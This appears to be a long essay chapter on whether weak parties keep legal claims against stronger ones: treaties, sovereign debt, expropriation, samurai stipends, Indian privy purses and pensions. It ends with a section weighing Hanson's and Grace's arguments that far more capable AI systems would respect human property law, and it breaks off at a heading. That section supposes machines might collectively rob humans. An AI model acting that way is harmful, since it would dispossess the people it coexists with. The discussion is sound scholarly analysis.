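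Native Americans had meanwhile gained other kinds of leverage. In 1924 Congress made all of them citizens, although some states kept them from voting for decades. In the 1960s activists in Washington State let the police arrest them for fishing under treaties from the 1850s, and in 1974 a federal judge ruled that the treaties entitled tribes to half the catch. Later, casinos gave some tribes money for lawyers and campaign donations. In New Zealand, Māori make up more than a sixth of the population and have reserved seats in Parliament.

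Many other citizens also came to think that their governments had behaved shamefully. Conscience is hard to separate from political pressure, since protests worked partly by appealing to conscience. How much others would lose if the treaties were honored probably mattered too. American courts have been more willing to award money or criminal jurisdiction than to take land from its current owners. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that an 1868 treaty did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation, in a region where states and farmers also compete for it.

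A treaty by itself therefore does not protect a party that can neither reward nor punish the stronger side. It can preserve a claim until people on the stronger side are willing to honor it, but the original owners may be long dead by then, and the remedy may be small. Under a 1794 treaty, the United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. In the same treaty, it promised never to disturb the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, on their land, but in the 1960s it flooded about 10,000 acres of that land behind a dam.

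## Why governments repay foreign lenders and spare foreign investors, and when they do not

A foreigner who lends to a government relies on a promise much like a treaty. He has no vote in the borrowing country and usually no army to enforce his claim, and no court can readily make a state pay. Most governments repay anyway, most of the time. Investors have traded such promises for two centuries, so economists can use bond prices and default records to measure how well governments have kept them.

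### Repaying in order to borrow again

In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) distinguish repudiation, in which a government openly refuses to pay as agreed, from default, which may be temporary. In a rescheduling, both sides agree to new payment dates. They regard nonpayment as nearly always a choice, because a government could almost always raise more foreign money by cutting spending at home enough.

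Their explanation of why governments pay is that they want to borrow again. A country that lives off copper or wheat has good years and bad ones, and loans let it keep its spending steady. Suppose a default would end its access to loans. Let y be the country's income this year, d the payment due after subtracting any new loan, and u(y) the benefit it gets from spending y. Let δ be its discount factor, and let V<sub>C</sub> and V<sub>D</sub> be the value of its future from next year on with credit and without it. The government repays if

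$$\delta\,(V_C - V_D) \ge u(y) - u(y-d).$$

The left side is the value of future credit, and the right side is the benefit the government loses today by paying. Suppose the left side equals 1 and the benefit from spending is the square root of the amount spent. In a good year, with an income of 100, a payment of 19 leaves 81 to spend and lowers the benefit by 1, from 10 to 9. In a bad year, with an income of 64, a payment of only 15 leaves 49 and also lowers the benefit by 1, from 8 to 7. A government that owes 17 will therefore pay in the good year and default in the bad one.

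Lenders who understand this will lend only up to a ceiling, which depends on how much a default would hurt the borrower. The threat of repudiation can therefore keep a poor country short of capital even if it never repudiates a debt. Each lender also has to know the country's total debt, since a loan that would be safe on its own may push the total over the ceiling.

In the 1930s incomes fell almost everywhere, and most governments of poor countries defaulted. Eaton and Gersovitz reproduce figures showing that at the end of 1935, borrowers were behind on interest for 77% of the Latin American dollar loans that Americans held, including all the loans to Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru.

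### Defaulting and saving instead

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, objected that a good reputation alone cannot support lending to governments. A government that defaults may lose access to loans, but it can use the money it would have repaid to protect itself against bad years.

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders need legal or other direct sanctions, because every indebted government would otherwise gain at some point by defaulting and using the money to save or buy insurance abroad. Suppose a country pays 5 a year on its debt and can borrow another 20 whenever the harvest fails. If it defaults and puts the 5 in a foreign bank each year, after four years it will have at least 20 of its own. To protect itself sooner, it can buy insurance and pay the premium in advance, so the insurer doesn't have to trust it. It also keeps the later payments that would have gone to its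 lenders. Lenders who foresaw this would never have made the loans.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that a defaulting government has somewhere safe to keep its savings and that cheating lenders doesn't damage its other relationships. Cole and Kehoe (1997) show in *Models of Sovereign Debt* that reputation can support large debts if a government that breaks its word to lenders looks untrustworthy to everyone else too. An ally might then doubt its treaties, and a manufacturer might decide not to build a factory in the country.

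In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examined historical evidence of reputation's effects and found that new borrowers paid higher interest than established ones with good records, and that their rates fell as they repaid. He also found that investors judged governments more harshly for defaulting in good times than in a depression, and thought especially well of those that kept paying when others had stopped.

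Argentina kept up most of its payments in the 1930s. Some historians think it feared that Britain would otherwise stop buying its beef, which would mean it paid to avoid a sanction rather than to protect its reputation. But Argentina was behind on only 24% of its American loans, although the United States bought much less from it than Britain did. This suggests that Argentina also cared about its reputation.

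### Courts and banks at home

A lender who wins a lawsuit against a state will find little to seize. Bulow and Rogoff's *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* notes that most poor countries keep few assets abroad compared with what they owe. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, a hedge fund spent years tracking down its property. In 2012 the fund persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy training ship, but the ship was home within months.

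A ruling in New York was much more effective. Most creditors had accepted new bonds worth far less than the old ones, and a judge barred Argentina from paying those creditors unless it also paid the funds that had refused the new bonds. The judge could punish banks that passed on the payments, even though he couldn't take the Argentine government's money. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the funds in 2016.

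A default can also hurt the government's own citizens. Banks hold government bonds, and when the bonds lose value, banks lend less to local businesses. Private credit falls more after a default in countries where banks hold more government bonds, and governments in those countries default less often. The risk of hurting its own citizens protects foreign lenders only as long as the government can't easily repay its citizens while defaulting on foreigners.

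None of these explanations seems sufficient alone. Creditors seldom impose sanctions, and defaulters can usually borrow again fairly soon. But a finance minister considering default has to worry about future loans, lawsuits and his own country's banks at the same time.

### Gunboats and customs houses

Before 1914, rich countries sometimes collected debts by force. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) covers 1870 to 1913, when creditors' governments used gunboats or put a defaulter under "fiscal house arrest", in which foreigners controlled part of its revenue. Egypt, for example, stopped paying its creditors in 1876. European officials took charge of much of its revenue, and Britain occupied the country in 1882.

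After such a "supersanction", countries managed their budgets more strictly, and the estimated chance of default on their new loans fell sharply. Lenders evidently trusted the foreign officials who now collected the customs duties. This shows that outside enforcement works, though the debtor's own promise may still not have been self-enforcing.

*How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, an earlier paper by Mitchener and Weidenmier, used data on nearly 9,000 pairs of trading countries. It found that trade between creditor and debtor countries declined significantly after a default only when the creditors used gunboats. Ordinary trade sanctions therefore don't seem to have been the reason debtors repaid.

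Force was also an option only against weak states. When several American states defaulted in the 1840s, British bondholders complained, but Britain did not send a fleet to collect the debts. Even against weak states, debt was often only one motive. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 partly because its civil wars had damaged their citizens' property.

The Confederacy's debts show how much lending a direct sanction might support. Its president, Jefferson Davis, had defended southern states that refused to pay their debts, so foreign lenders had little reason to trust him. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier, 2004) reports that the Confederate government still sold cotton-backed bonds in England, mainly to settle overdue bills with gun suppliers who had cut off its credit. Its need for guns gave it a strong reason to pay, and it was still making payments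 in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2% of its spending, and Weidenmier concludes that larger loans would have required a reputation for repaying or some other sanction.

Hinrichsen's *When Nations Can't Default* describes a 1907 treaty, signed at The Hague, which adopted the principle that countries should not use their armies to collect government debts. The treaty made an exception for debtors that refused arbitration. Private lenders still lent large sums to poor countries in the 1920s and again in the 1970s, so they didn't need the threat of military force to think the loans worthwhile.

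### Two centuries of defaults

NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* summarizes a study by Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch, who collected about 220,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York from 1815 to 2016. Since 1826, Greece has defaulted on its foreign bonds seven times, Russia four, China eight, Venezuela nine and Mexico ten. An investor who held a global portfolio of foreign-currency government bonds would still have earned an average of 6.77% a year after inflation, about as much as from stocks. Returns were between 5% and 10% in most decades but particularly low between the world wars.

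Lenders did well because they charged higher interest to cover the risk of default and usually recovered part of their money after one. Suppose a bond pays 4 percentage points a year more than a safe one, and each year there is a 3% chance of a default that costs the holder 45% of his money. The expected loss is 1.35 points a year, which leaves him 2.65 points ahead on average. Someone who owns many countries' bonds can expect to earn about that much extra, but a retired couple with all their savings in one country's bonds may lose nearly half of them.

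The 45% in this example is close to the average "haircut", the share of their claim that creditors lose in a debt restructuring. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 327 restructurings since 1815. Individual haircuts ranged from nothing to 100%, and their distribution changed very little over two centuries. The restructurings belonged to 205 separate periods of default, or roughly one new period a year worldwide. Governments increasingly restructure more than once before a crisis ends.

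Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that poorer countries, first-time borrowers and countries with longer crises imposed larger haircuts. The largest losses came from wars, revolutions and the breakup of empires. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated all the tsar's debts, and in 1996 Russia agreed to pay French holders a small fraction of what they had lost.

Bargaining can explain partial payment. Suppose a government owes 100. Its creditors could disrupt its trade, which would cost the country 60 and bring them only 20. The government will pay up to 60 to avoid this, and the creditors will accept anything above 20, so they can settle on an amount in between, such as 55. In a richer model, Bulow and Rogoff found that lenders who can threaten harsher penalties may not get any more money. An unexpected rise in world interest rates can even help the debtor, because lenders become more impatient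 to settle.

Defaults have therefore weakened the system of international lending much more often than they have ended it. Governments that default usually negotiate, pay something and borrow again. But the rule they follow is weaker than the one in the contract. It is closer to paying in full in ordinary times and, in bad times, paying about as much as creditors can make them pay.

### After the mine is built

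A foreign company that owns a mine is more exposed than a lender because it can't move the mine out of the country. The economist Raymond Vernon called this situation an "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). The company has the most bargaining power before it invests and loses much of it afterward.

Suppose a copper mine costs 600 to build, produces copper worth 200 a year and costs 80 a year to run. The company needs a profit of 60 a year to justify the investment, so it will build the mine only if it expects to be taxed at most 60 a year. Once it has spent the 600, it will keep digging as long as its revenue covers its running costs and the tax, so the government can raise the tax to almost 120 a year.

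The government could also seize the mine. If its own engineers can produce copper worth only 130 a year, seizure would bring the government 50, less than the original tax, so it would do better to leave the company in charge. But once the company has trained those engineers well enough to produce 150, seizure would bring 70, and the government would no longer need the company.

Chile's copper mines went through several of these stages. American companies had developed the largest ones, and in the 1960s the Chilean state negotiated higher taxes and then bought majority shares. In 1971 Chile's congress voted unanimously to nationalize them. President Salvador Allende subtracted what he considered past excess profits from the compensation, which left the owners of the largest mines with nothing. The military government that overthrew him in 1973 agreed to pay the companies but kept the mines.

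Foreign-owned factories are often safer from expropriation than mines or oil fields, because a factory may depend on its owner for designs, parts and customers abroad. Hajzler (2014), in *Resource-based FDI and expropriation in developing economies*, confirms that governments expropriate foreign investments in resource extraction more than in other industries. Yet resources make up a larger share of foreign investment in countries that are more likely to expropriate. This may be partly because a copper company has to go where there is copper, while a shirt maker can choose a safer country.

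### The wave of the 1970s

Stephen Kobrin counted more than 500 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1979, most of them in the 1970s. The yearly number peaked at around 80 in 1975. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 and found hardly any new cases after the early 1980s. Expropriations became more common again from the mid-1990s, especially in mining and petroleum, but stayed far below their earlier peak.

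One reason for the fall is that governments had already taken many of the obvious targets. The main oil exporters, for example, gained control of most of their oil during the 1970s. Many commodity prices also fell in the 1980s, which made mines less attractive to seize. Expropriations tend to rise and fall with mineral prices. After the debt crisis that began in 1982, governments in Latin America and Africa also badly needed foreign money. Data for 1971 to 2006 indicate that governments in financial crises expropriated less.

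Legal protection probably contributed to the fall in expropriations, though it's hard to say how much. From the 1980s, and especially in the 1990s, governments signed many investment treaties that promised compensation for expropriation and let investors take disputes to international arbitrators. But expropriations had fallen before most of these treaties existed. Awards can also take years to collect, as ConocoPhillips found after arbitrators ordered Venezuela in 2019 to pay it more than $8 billion for oil projects lost in 2007.

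The counts of expropriations leave out many of the ways a government can harm an investor without seizing the business. It can raise taxes, refuse permits or hold down prices until the business is nearly worthless. Part of the decline in expropriation may therefore reflect governments switching to these methods, which resemble a partial default because the owner keeps the title but loses some of the income.

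Governments also don't always do what would benefit their country. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether governments that expropriate selectively do so by weighing national costs and benefits based on each industry's technology. It found no support for this and concluded that political self-interest better explains selective expropriations. A president facing an election may gain from a popular seizure even if it deters investment for a decade.

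### The frozen Russian reserves

In these cases the weaker or poorer state usually did the taking. Since 2022 some of the world's richest countries have had to decide whether to take the savings of Russia's central bank. They froze about $300 billion of its reserves days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 the U.S. Treasury stopped Russia from using reserves held in America to pay its bondholders. Russia missed payments, and S&P, a credit rating agency, declared it in partial default. A government that wants to default and live off savings abroad, as in Bulow and Rogoff's argument, now risks having another government freeze those savings.

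About €210 billion of the money is in the European Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. In December 2025 the EU agreed to keep this money frozen for as long as needed, according to Dawn's *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets* (2025). Until then, members had voted on the freeze every six months, so a single country could have ended it. The EU also considered lending Ukraine up to €165 billion of the frozen money. ECFR's *Seven things to know about the EU's €90bn loan to Ukraine* describes how leaders agreed at a summit that month to borrow €90 billion instead. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had said Moscow warned that he and his country would "feel the consequences for eternity" if they confiscated the assets.

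By late November 2026 the EU had still not confiscated the principal, but it had claimed a broader right to use it. Ukraine has to repay the €90 billion loan only after Russia pays reparations, and Fakti's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations* reports that the EU reserves the right to use the assets to repay the loan if Russia refuses. On November 18 the European Commission proposed lending up to €45 billion more on similar terms. Member governments and the European Parliament had not yet approved this.

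The EU already spends extraordinary income from the frozen Russian money on Ukraine. It argues that this income belongs to Euroclear, which owes Russia no interest on the cash. Report's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), citing Russian media, says the assets will stay frozen for at least 35 years. That figure comes from dividing about €140 billion of planned repayments by income of up to €4 billion a year, and no law sets a 35-year term.

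Russia has responded in its own courts. In May, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion rubles, then about $250 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). Euroclear lost two appeals and sued in Belgium to block enforcement. Russia could still try to seize Euroclear's assets in countries such as China or Kazakhstan.

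The European Central Bank also warned that confiscation might make other countries less willing to hold euros. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their previous pace, although inflation and a wish to diversify were probably among the reasons. The euro's share of the world's reserves stayed at around a fifth, so the freeze caused no general flight from the currency. Other governments may have thought they would be safe as long as they didn't invade a neighbor, or they may have had few good alternatives.

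Russia can retaliate because it has a large army and European companies still own property there, so we can't tell from this case how much the fear of precedent alone would restrain the strong. Afghanistan's central bank had much less protection. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of its reserves. Six months later President Joe Biden ordered half the money set aside for a fund outside Taliban control and left the other half frozen while relatives of people killed on September 11, 2001 tried to claim it in court. A judge ruled against the relatives in 2023, but the money did not go back to Kabul.

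### Small lenders and large ones

Fear of losing credit or investment doesn't protect a party that can neither reward nor punish the strong. Wanting new loans doesn't by itself give a government a reason to repay someone who will never lend again. Such a lender is safer if he holds the same bond as the large lenders, as the widow who owned British government debt did.

Even then, a small lender may recover less than a hedge fund. Hundreds of thousands of Italian households had bought Argentine bonds before the default of 2001. In 2005 Argentina offered creditors new bonds worth roughly 30% of what it owed them, and most accepted. About 50,000 of the Italians held out until 2016 and received a total of one and a half times their original principal, including 15 years of missed interest. The hedge fund that had tried to seize the ship got more than three times the principal of its bonds.

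## Owners who were no longer useful or dangerous

The Italian households who held out for payment from Argentina had an advantage, because hedge funds with good lawyers held the same bonds. Japan's samurai and India's princes held claims that nobody else shared. Governments had granted these claims to the samurai in return for fighting and to the princes in return for giving up their thrones. Both groups lost their claims within a generation of losing their power.

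### The samurai stipends

Until 1867 Japan's military rulers, the shoguns, and some 250 to 300 regional lords paid their samurai hereditary stipends, mostly in rice. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, samurai families made up 5% or 6% of about thirty million people, and the stipends took more than half of what a lord's domain spent. In 1868 samurai, mainly from the southwest, overthrew the shogun's regime and formed a government in the emperor's name. They then began to end the privileges of their own class.

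Japan's new government treated the defeated side worst. Nakamura calculates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that by January 1870 it had cut the stipends of the shogun's own retainers by about 82%. The domains also cut stipends, by 38% overall, before the government abolished the domains in August 1871 and took over the payments.

In January 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed samurai to fight. That December it put a tax on stipends, from 0.2% on the smallest to 35% on the largest, and set the money aside for the army that was replacing the samurai. The government also offered to buy out the smaller stipends. A samurai who gave up a hereditary stipend got six years' worth, half in cash and half in government certificates like the one shown in the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate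 for the Stipend*. About 95,000 men accepted, but many spent the money on living costs, and the government withdrew the offer in July 1875.

The remaining stipends still took about a third of the government's revenue. On August 5, 1876, it ordered their holders to exchange them for bonds, and 313,517 people received a total of 174.6 million yen in bonds.

| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Average bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of former income after tax |
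|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 6% | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 7% | 88–98% |

A samurai in the bottom row who got a bond worth 14 years' stipend at 7% kept 98% of his income, but earlier cuts had already made that income very small. The average bond in that row paid about 8 sen (hundredths of a yen) a day, when a laborer earned 24. The interest was also fixed in yen, so it didn't rise with the price of rice. Inflation after 1877 reduced what it could buy, and many samurai sold or pawned their bonds. In the areas for which Nakamura has figures, they held only 17.8% of the original amount by 1882 or 1883.

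The former lords did much better, although they lost the largest share of their income in 1876. When they surrendered their domains in 1869, they had territory to trade for good terms, and the government let each keep a tenth of his domain's revenue for himself. Many had been living on less. Sixty-seven people, all from this class, later received bonds worth more than 100,000 yen each.

The samurai could still make some trouble, which may explain why holders of stipends that could legally be sold got ten years' worth at 10% interest, enough to replace the whole stipend. About 92% of these stipends were in Kagoshima, home of some of the best soldiers of 1868. Kagoshima's samurai rebelled in 1877 anyway, and the government needed eight months to defeat them. The government had ended the stipends while the samurai were still dangerous, but only after building an army that could beat them.

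The government was just as selective with the domains' creditors. Foreign lenders were owed 4 million yen, and the government paid them 3.45 million in cash. It also tacitly let domains repay farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, because it feared an armed revolt. The other Japanese lenders lost about 80% of their money on average, and big moneylenders in Osaka went bankrupt one after another.

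Some samurai thought the stipends were wrong. In 1874 Abei Iwane, a former samurai from a defeated domain, complained to his governor that officials wouldn't let him give up his stipend. He wrote that anyone who took unearned income for a day deprived someone else of a day's labor. Moral concern can therefore work against rentiers, people who live on income from property and supply no labor.

### The Indian privy purses

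When British rule ended in August 1947, India had more than 550 princely states, whose rulers had governed internal affairs under British supervision. The new government persuaded nearly all the rulers to join India and then to dissolve their states. In return, it promised them tax-free yearly payments called privy purses and let them keep their titles and private property.

Under the usual formula, a ruler's annual purse was 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of the rest, and the purse was capped at 1 million. The ruler of a state with 1.5 million in revenue got 130,000. Eleven important rulers got more than the cap, while the ruler of tiny Katodia got 192 rupees. The purses came to about 58 million rupees a year, compared with the perhaps 200 million the rulers had been spending on themselves and their families.

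Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible, called this a small price for a "bloodless revolution". In the debates of the Rajya Sabha (1967), the upper house of Parliament, a member quoted Patel on the rulers' "capacity for mischief and trouble". By 1967 the rulers had much less of that capacity, and the same member called the payments blood money taken from the hungry.

The constitution of 1950 protected the purses unusually well, guaranteeing them by name and exempting them from Parliament's yearly vote on spending. But two thirds of the members voting in each house could amend the guarantee, and the rulers had already given up their territory and troops.

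The princes still had money and local prestige, and several joined the opposition Swatantra Party, which beat a number of candidates from the ruling Congress party in 1967. Geographic Insights, a Harvard website, suggests that this may have prompted Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to try to abolish their privy purses. In September 1970 her constitutional amendment passed the lower house but failed in the upper one, where the vote was 149 to 75, less than one vote short of two thirds. A few hours later the president withdrew recognition from every ruler in the country, which would have stopped the payments without an amendment.

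The Supreme Court struck down his order that December by nine votes to two. The government had argued that the purses were political pensions, which it could end as a matter of policy. Shah (1970), writing for seven of the judges in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, answered that the president had no political power outside the constitution and could not use his power of recognition to nullify its guarantees.

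The princes kept their purses for about a year after the ruling. Gandhi won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house in March 1971, and that December Parliament abolished the purses by amendment. The statement of reasons attached to Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) appeals to an egalitarian social order. Asian Voice's *Breach of Faith*, a column critical of the abolition, puts the yearly cost by then at about 40 million rupees, or roughly 0.07 rupees per Indian, so saving money can hardly have been the main aim.

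A former co-ruler with a purse of 49,720 rupees sued in 1972. In extracts on the legal website Tax Management India (1993), lawyers for the princes argue that the purses were the agreed price of their sovereignty, so ending them was a breach of faith. The Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment in February 1993 in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993). According to Tax Management India, the court found no violation of the right to equality, because Parliament had treated all the rulers alike.

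The princes generally kept their palaces, and several turned them into hotels. Palaces were private property, which millions of other Indians also held in smaller amounts, but only former rulers and their heirs had privy purses.

### The British landowners

Britain's landed families also lost most of their power, but Parliament mostly left them their land. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap American grain, and the price of wheat fell by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. English farm rents fell by around a quarter, and by more in the grain-growing counties.

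Taxes took a growing share of what remained. In 1894 Parliament introduced an estate duty with a top rate of 8%, which rose to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. A family that pays 40% at each death and spends all its income in between has 22% of its estate left after three deaths. Many families avoided much of the tax by giving property away early or putting it in trusts, so they paid less than the top rates.

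Landowners would have lost influence even without these taxes. If a family's fortune grows by 1% a year and the nation's wealth by 2%, the family is 2.7 times richer after a century, but its share of the total has shrunk by 63%. Some landowners bought railway shares, but many new firms paid for their growth out of their own profits and never needed landowners' money. (Some writers expect the same to happen to humans who try to live off capital in an economy run by AI.) Landowners also lost political power. In 1911 the House of Lords, which they had long dominated, lost its power to block taxes.

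The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that aristocrats and gentry still owned about 30% of England. It probably helped that a duke held his land under much the same law as a farmer or a homeowner, and that estate duty applied to rich manufacturers too. Irish landlords faced a more direct threat from tenants who organized and withheld rent. Even there, from 1903, Parliament lent tenants the money to buy their farms and gave the landlords who sold a 12% bonus.

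### Pensioners and people who cannot work

Retired people are the largest group who live on legal claims without working. Rich countries spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions, even though the law often protects these claims less than it protected the privy purses. In 1956 the American government deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, for having been a Communist in the 1930s, and stopped his pension, although he had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop his pension by five votes to four, reasoning that Social Security benefits are not property in the ordinary sense and that Congress must be free to change them. Congress has since trimmed future benefits, but tens of millions of people still receive their pensions every month.

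Votes are an obvious explanation. In 1959, 35% of Americans over 65 were poor, compared with 27% of children. By 2019 the figures were 9% and 14%, so poverty had fallen far more among older people, who vote in large numbers, than among children, who can't vote.

But in 1909 Britain introduced a pension for poor people over 70, and most of the first recipients were women, who couldn't vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. The economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than otherwise similar dictatorships. Dictators don't need pensioners' votes, though they may still fear angry pensioners and their children.

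Family ties probably mattered in 1909, since a pension relieved sons and daughters of part of the cost of supporting their parents. People also expect to grow old, whereas no adult expects to be a child again. These two motives could explain the American poverty figures just as well as votes do, and we can't tell from the figures which mattered more.

People who have been disabled since childhood offer a somewhat better comparison. They have families, and most can vote, but few healthy workers expect to be in their position. In 2026 an American who has never been able to work can get at most $994 a month from the federal program for poor disabled people, and generally loses it if he has more than $2,000 in savings. The average retired worker gets about $2,070 a month, with no limit on savings. Part of the gap exists because people believe retired workers earned their pensions by paying in,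 which is as much a moral reason as a selfish one.

Moral concern with little else behind it is usually weaker, as the small sums that rich countries spend on foreign aid suggest.

Several of these causes combined in the worst case. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government gassed more than 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and homes for the disabled, whom it considered a burden. Relatives became suspicious when they received false death notices. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings as murder in a sermon. He also warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home crippled might be next. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, until the end of the war. Galen's appeal to self-interest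 was stronger than most warnings about precedent, because any German could become disabled.

### When oil pays for the government

A government that lives on oil needs its citizens' labor and taxes less, so citizens should have less leverage over it. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. He found that low taxes were one reason, and that oil states also spent more on soldiers and on benefits to keep people quiet. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than others to be ruled by autocrats.

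Many of these countries might have been dictatorships even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their estimates countries became slightly more democratic.

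Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. They reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after that decade. This answer is persuasive because oil money can't free a government from relying on taxpayers until the government receives it. It seems most likely that oil helps existing dictators stay in power and does much less harm to established democracies.

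Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It has since saved about $2 trillion in a public fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. That covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, so Norwegians still have to work and pay high taxes. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle oil money well, but we can't learn from it how a government would treat citizens whose taxes it didn't need.

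The Gulf monarchies come closer. Qatar's citizens are only about a tenth of its population, and migrants do most of the work. Yet citizens pay no income tax and get free health care and well-paid government jobs, while migrants have far fewer rights. Being a citizen matters more there than being useful. Fear of revolt still plays a part, since Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on its people in 2011, when revolts were toppling other Arab rulers. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, the president's family and allies have kept much of the oil money, and most people are poor.

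### How far these cases can be trusted

The samurai and the princes are well known partly because they lost their payments, while harmless claims that governments keep paying attract less attention. In Lucknow, India, for instance, officials still pay hereditary pensions to descendants of the nawabs of Awadh, whose kingdom the British annexed in 1856. Some are worth only a few rupees a month, too little for any politician to win votes by abolishing them.

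Even rich former rulers sometimes keep their property. In 1926, eight years after Germany's princes lost their thrones, Germans voted on whether to take the princes' property without compensation. President Paul von Hindenburg had warned that other owners could be next. The proposal received 14.5 million votes but failed because it needed the support of half the electorate, or nearly 20 million people. So we can't infer from the Japanese and Indian cases how often owners lose their claims once they stop being useful or dangerous.

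The samurai and the Indian princes are better evidence of how such owners lose their property. Neither government had to send soldiers to take the money. Japan taxed the samurai's stipends and then exchanged them for bonds on its own terms, and India amended its constitution to end the princes' payments. The losers were also citizens who could find other roles. Some samurai became officials, teachers and policemen, and some princes won seats in Parliament. None of these cases involves a group that could never be useful again.

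Owners who can neither reward nor punish the powerful have therefore been safest when their claims were hard to separate from other people's, as with English estates, or when the powerful expected to need the same protection themselves. The second condition protects pensioners unusually well, because nearly every voter, minister and general hopes to draw a pension one day.

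## The argument that AI systems would keep the law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worry too much about the values of future machines. Once machines are vastly more capable than humans, he wrote, humans will be much like retirees choosing a country. Someone who retires abroad lives on savings, with no job to lose there and usually no vote. Retirees choose a country for its low prices, good company and neighbors who respect the law, rather than by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values.

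The comparison explains why humans would want law-abiding machines, but not why the machines would obey the law. Later writers have offered several explanations, which rest on quite different assumptions about humans and AI systems.

### One law for both

Hanson's main condition is that the machines keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he finds no reason to fear robots more than foreigners, and he considers fear of strangers a leftover from evolution. Richer neighbors may outbid humans for houses with a sea view, but modest savings could still support many descendants if property is secure. He takes the remaining risks, war and theft, seriously. He advises that humans and robots live intermingled, so that alliances cut across the two groups, and that institutions treat them alike.

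Hanson mentions that horses did badly when cars replaced them, because most could no longer do enough work to cover their upkeep. Humans, unlike horses, would own a great deal, so his case depends on whether the machines would let them keep it. Humans might lack some of the protection that a retiree abroad has, since her neighbors expect to grow old too and her own government may complain if someone robs her.

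### Siding with the victim

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first found Hanson's claim unlikely. She changed her mind somewhat after working out what law does. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and everyone suffers from constant conflict. Law, in her account, is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked in a smaller conflict. It can protect even the weakest victim, as long as the group keeps its commitment and holds most of the power.

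Two of the things that hold such a group together don't depend on human nature. First, deserters have to leave together, so anyone organizing a robbery by the majority must recruit people in secret, and each recruit could report him and might be punished for keeping quiet. Second, one successful robbery makes people expect others to join the next one, so many who could join the first have reason to fear becoming victims later.

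Compassion and conformity also help uphold the law, but machines might have less of either. Grace found it hard to tell how much compassion contributes. Most people wouldn't rob left-handed people even if they could get away with it, so the safety of left-handed people is weak evidence that the law protects them. Hated minorities would be a better test. She suspected that law protects them to some degree, but she hadn't looked into it much.

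The history of such minorities weakens her first reason. When Edward I expelled England's Jews, or the American government removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, nobody had to recruit in secret, because the government announced the decision and each supporter could see that others would go along. Grace would call this an attempt to desert the law, even if a legislature approved it. That is a fair use of the word, but then deserting the law can be easy when lawmakers lead it.

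Grace recognized that her second reason fails if there is an obvious place to stop. A sharp line between humans and machines would let each machine guess which side the others would take, without risky conversations. It would also make robbing humans look like a special case. She therefore thought humans would be safer among a wide range of machines and human–machine mixtures, with trade and friendship between them. The worst choice would be to give the two groups different laws from the start.

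### The present law as a prisoner's dilemma

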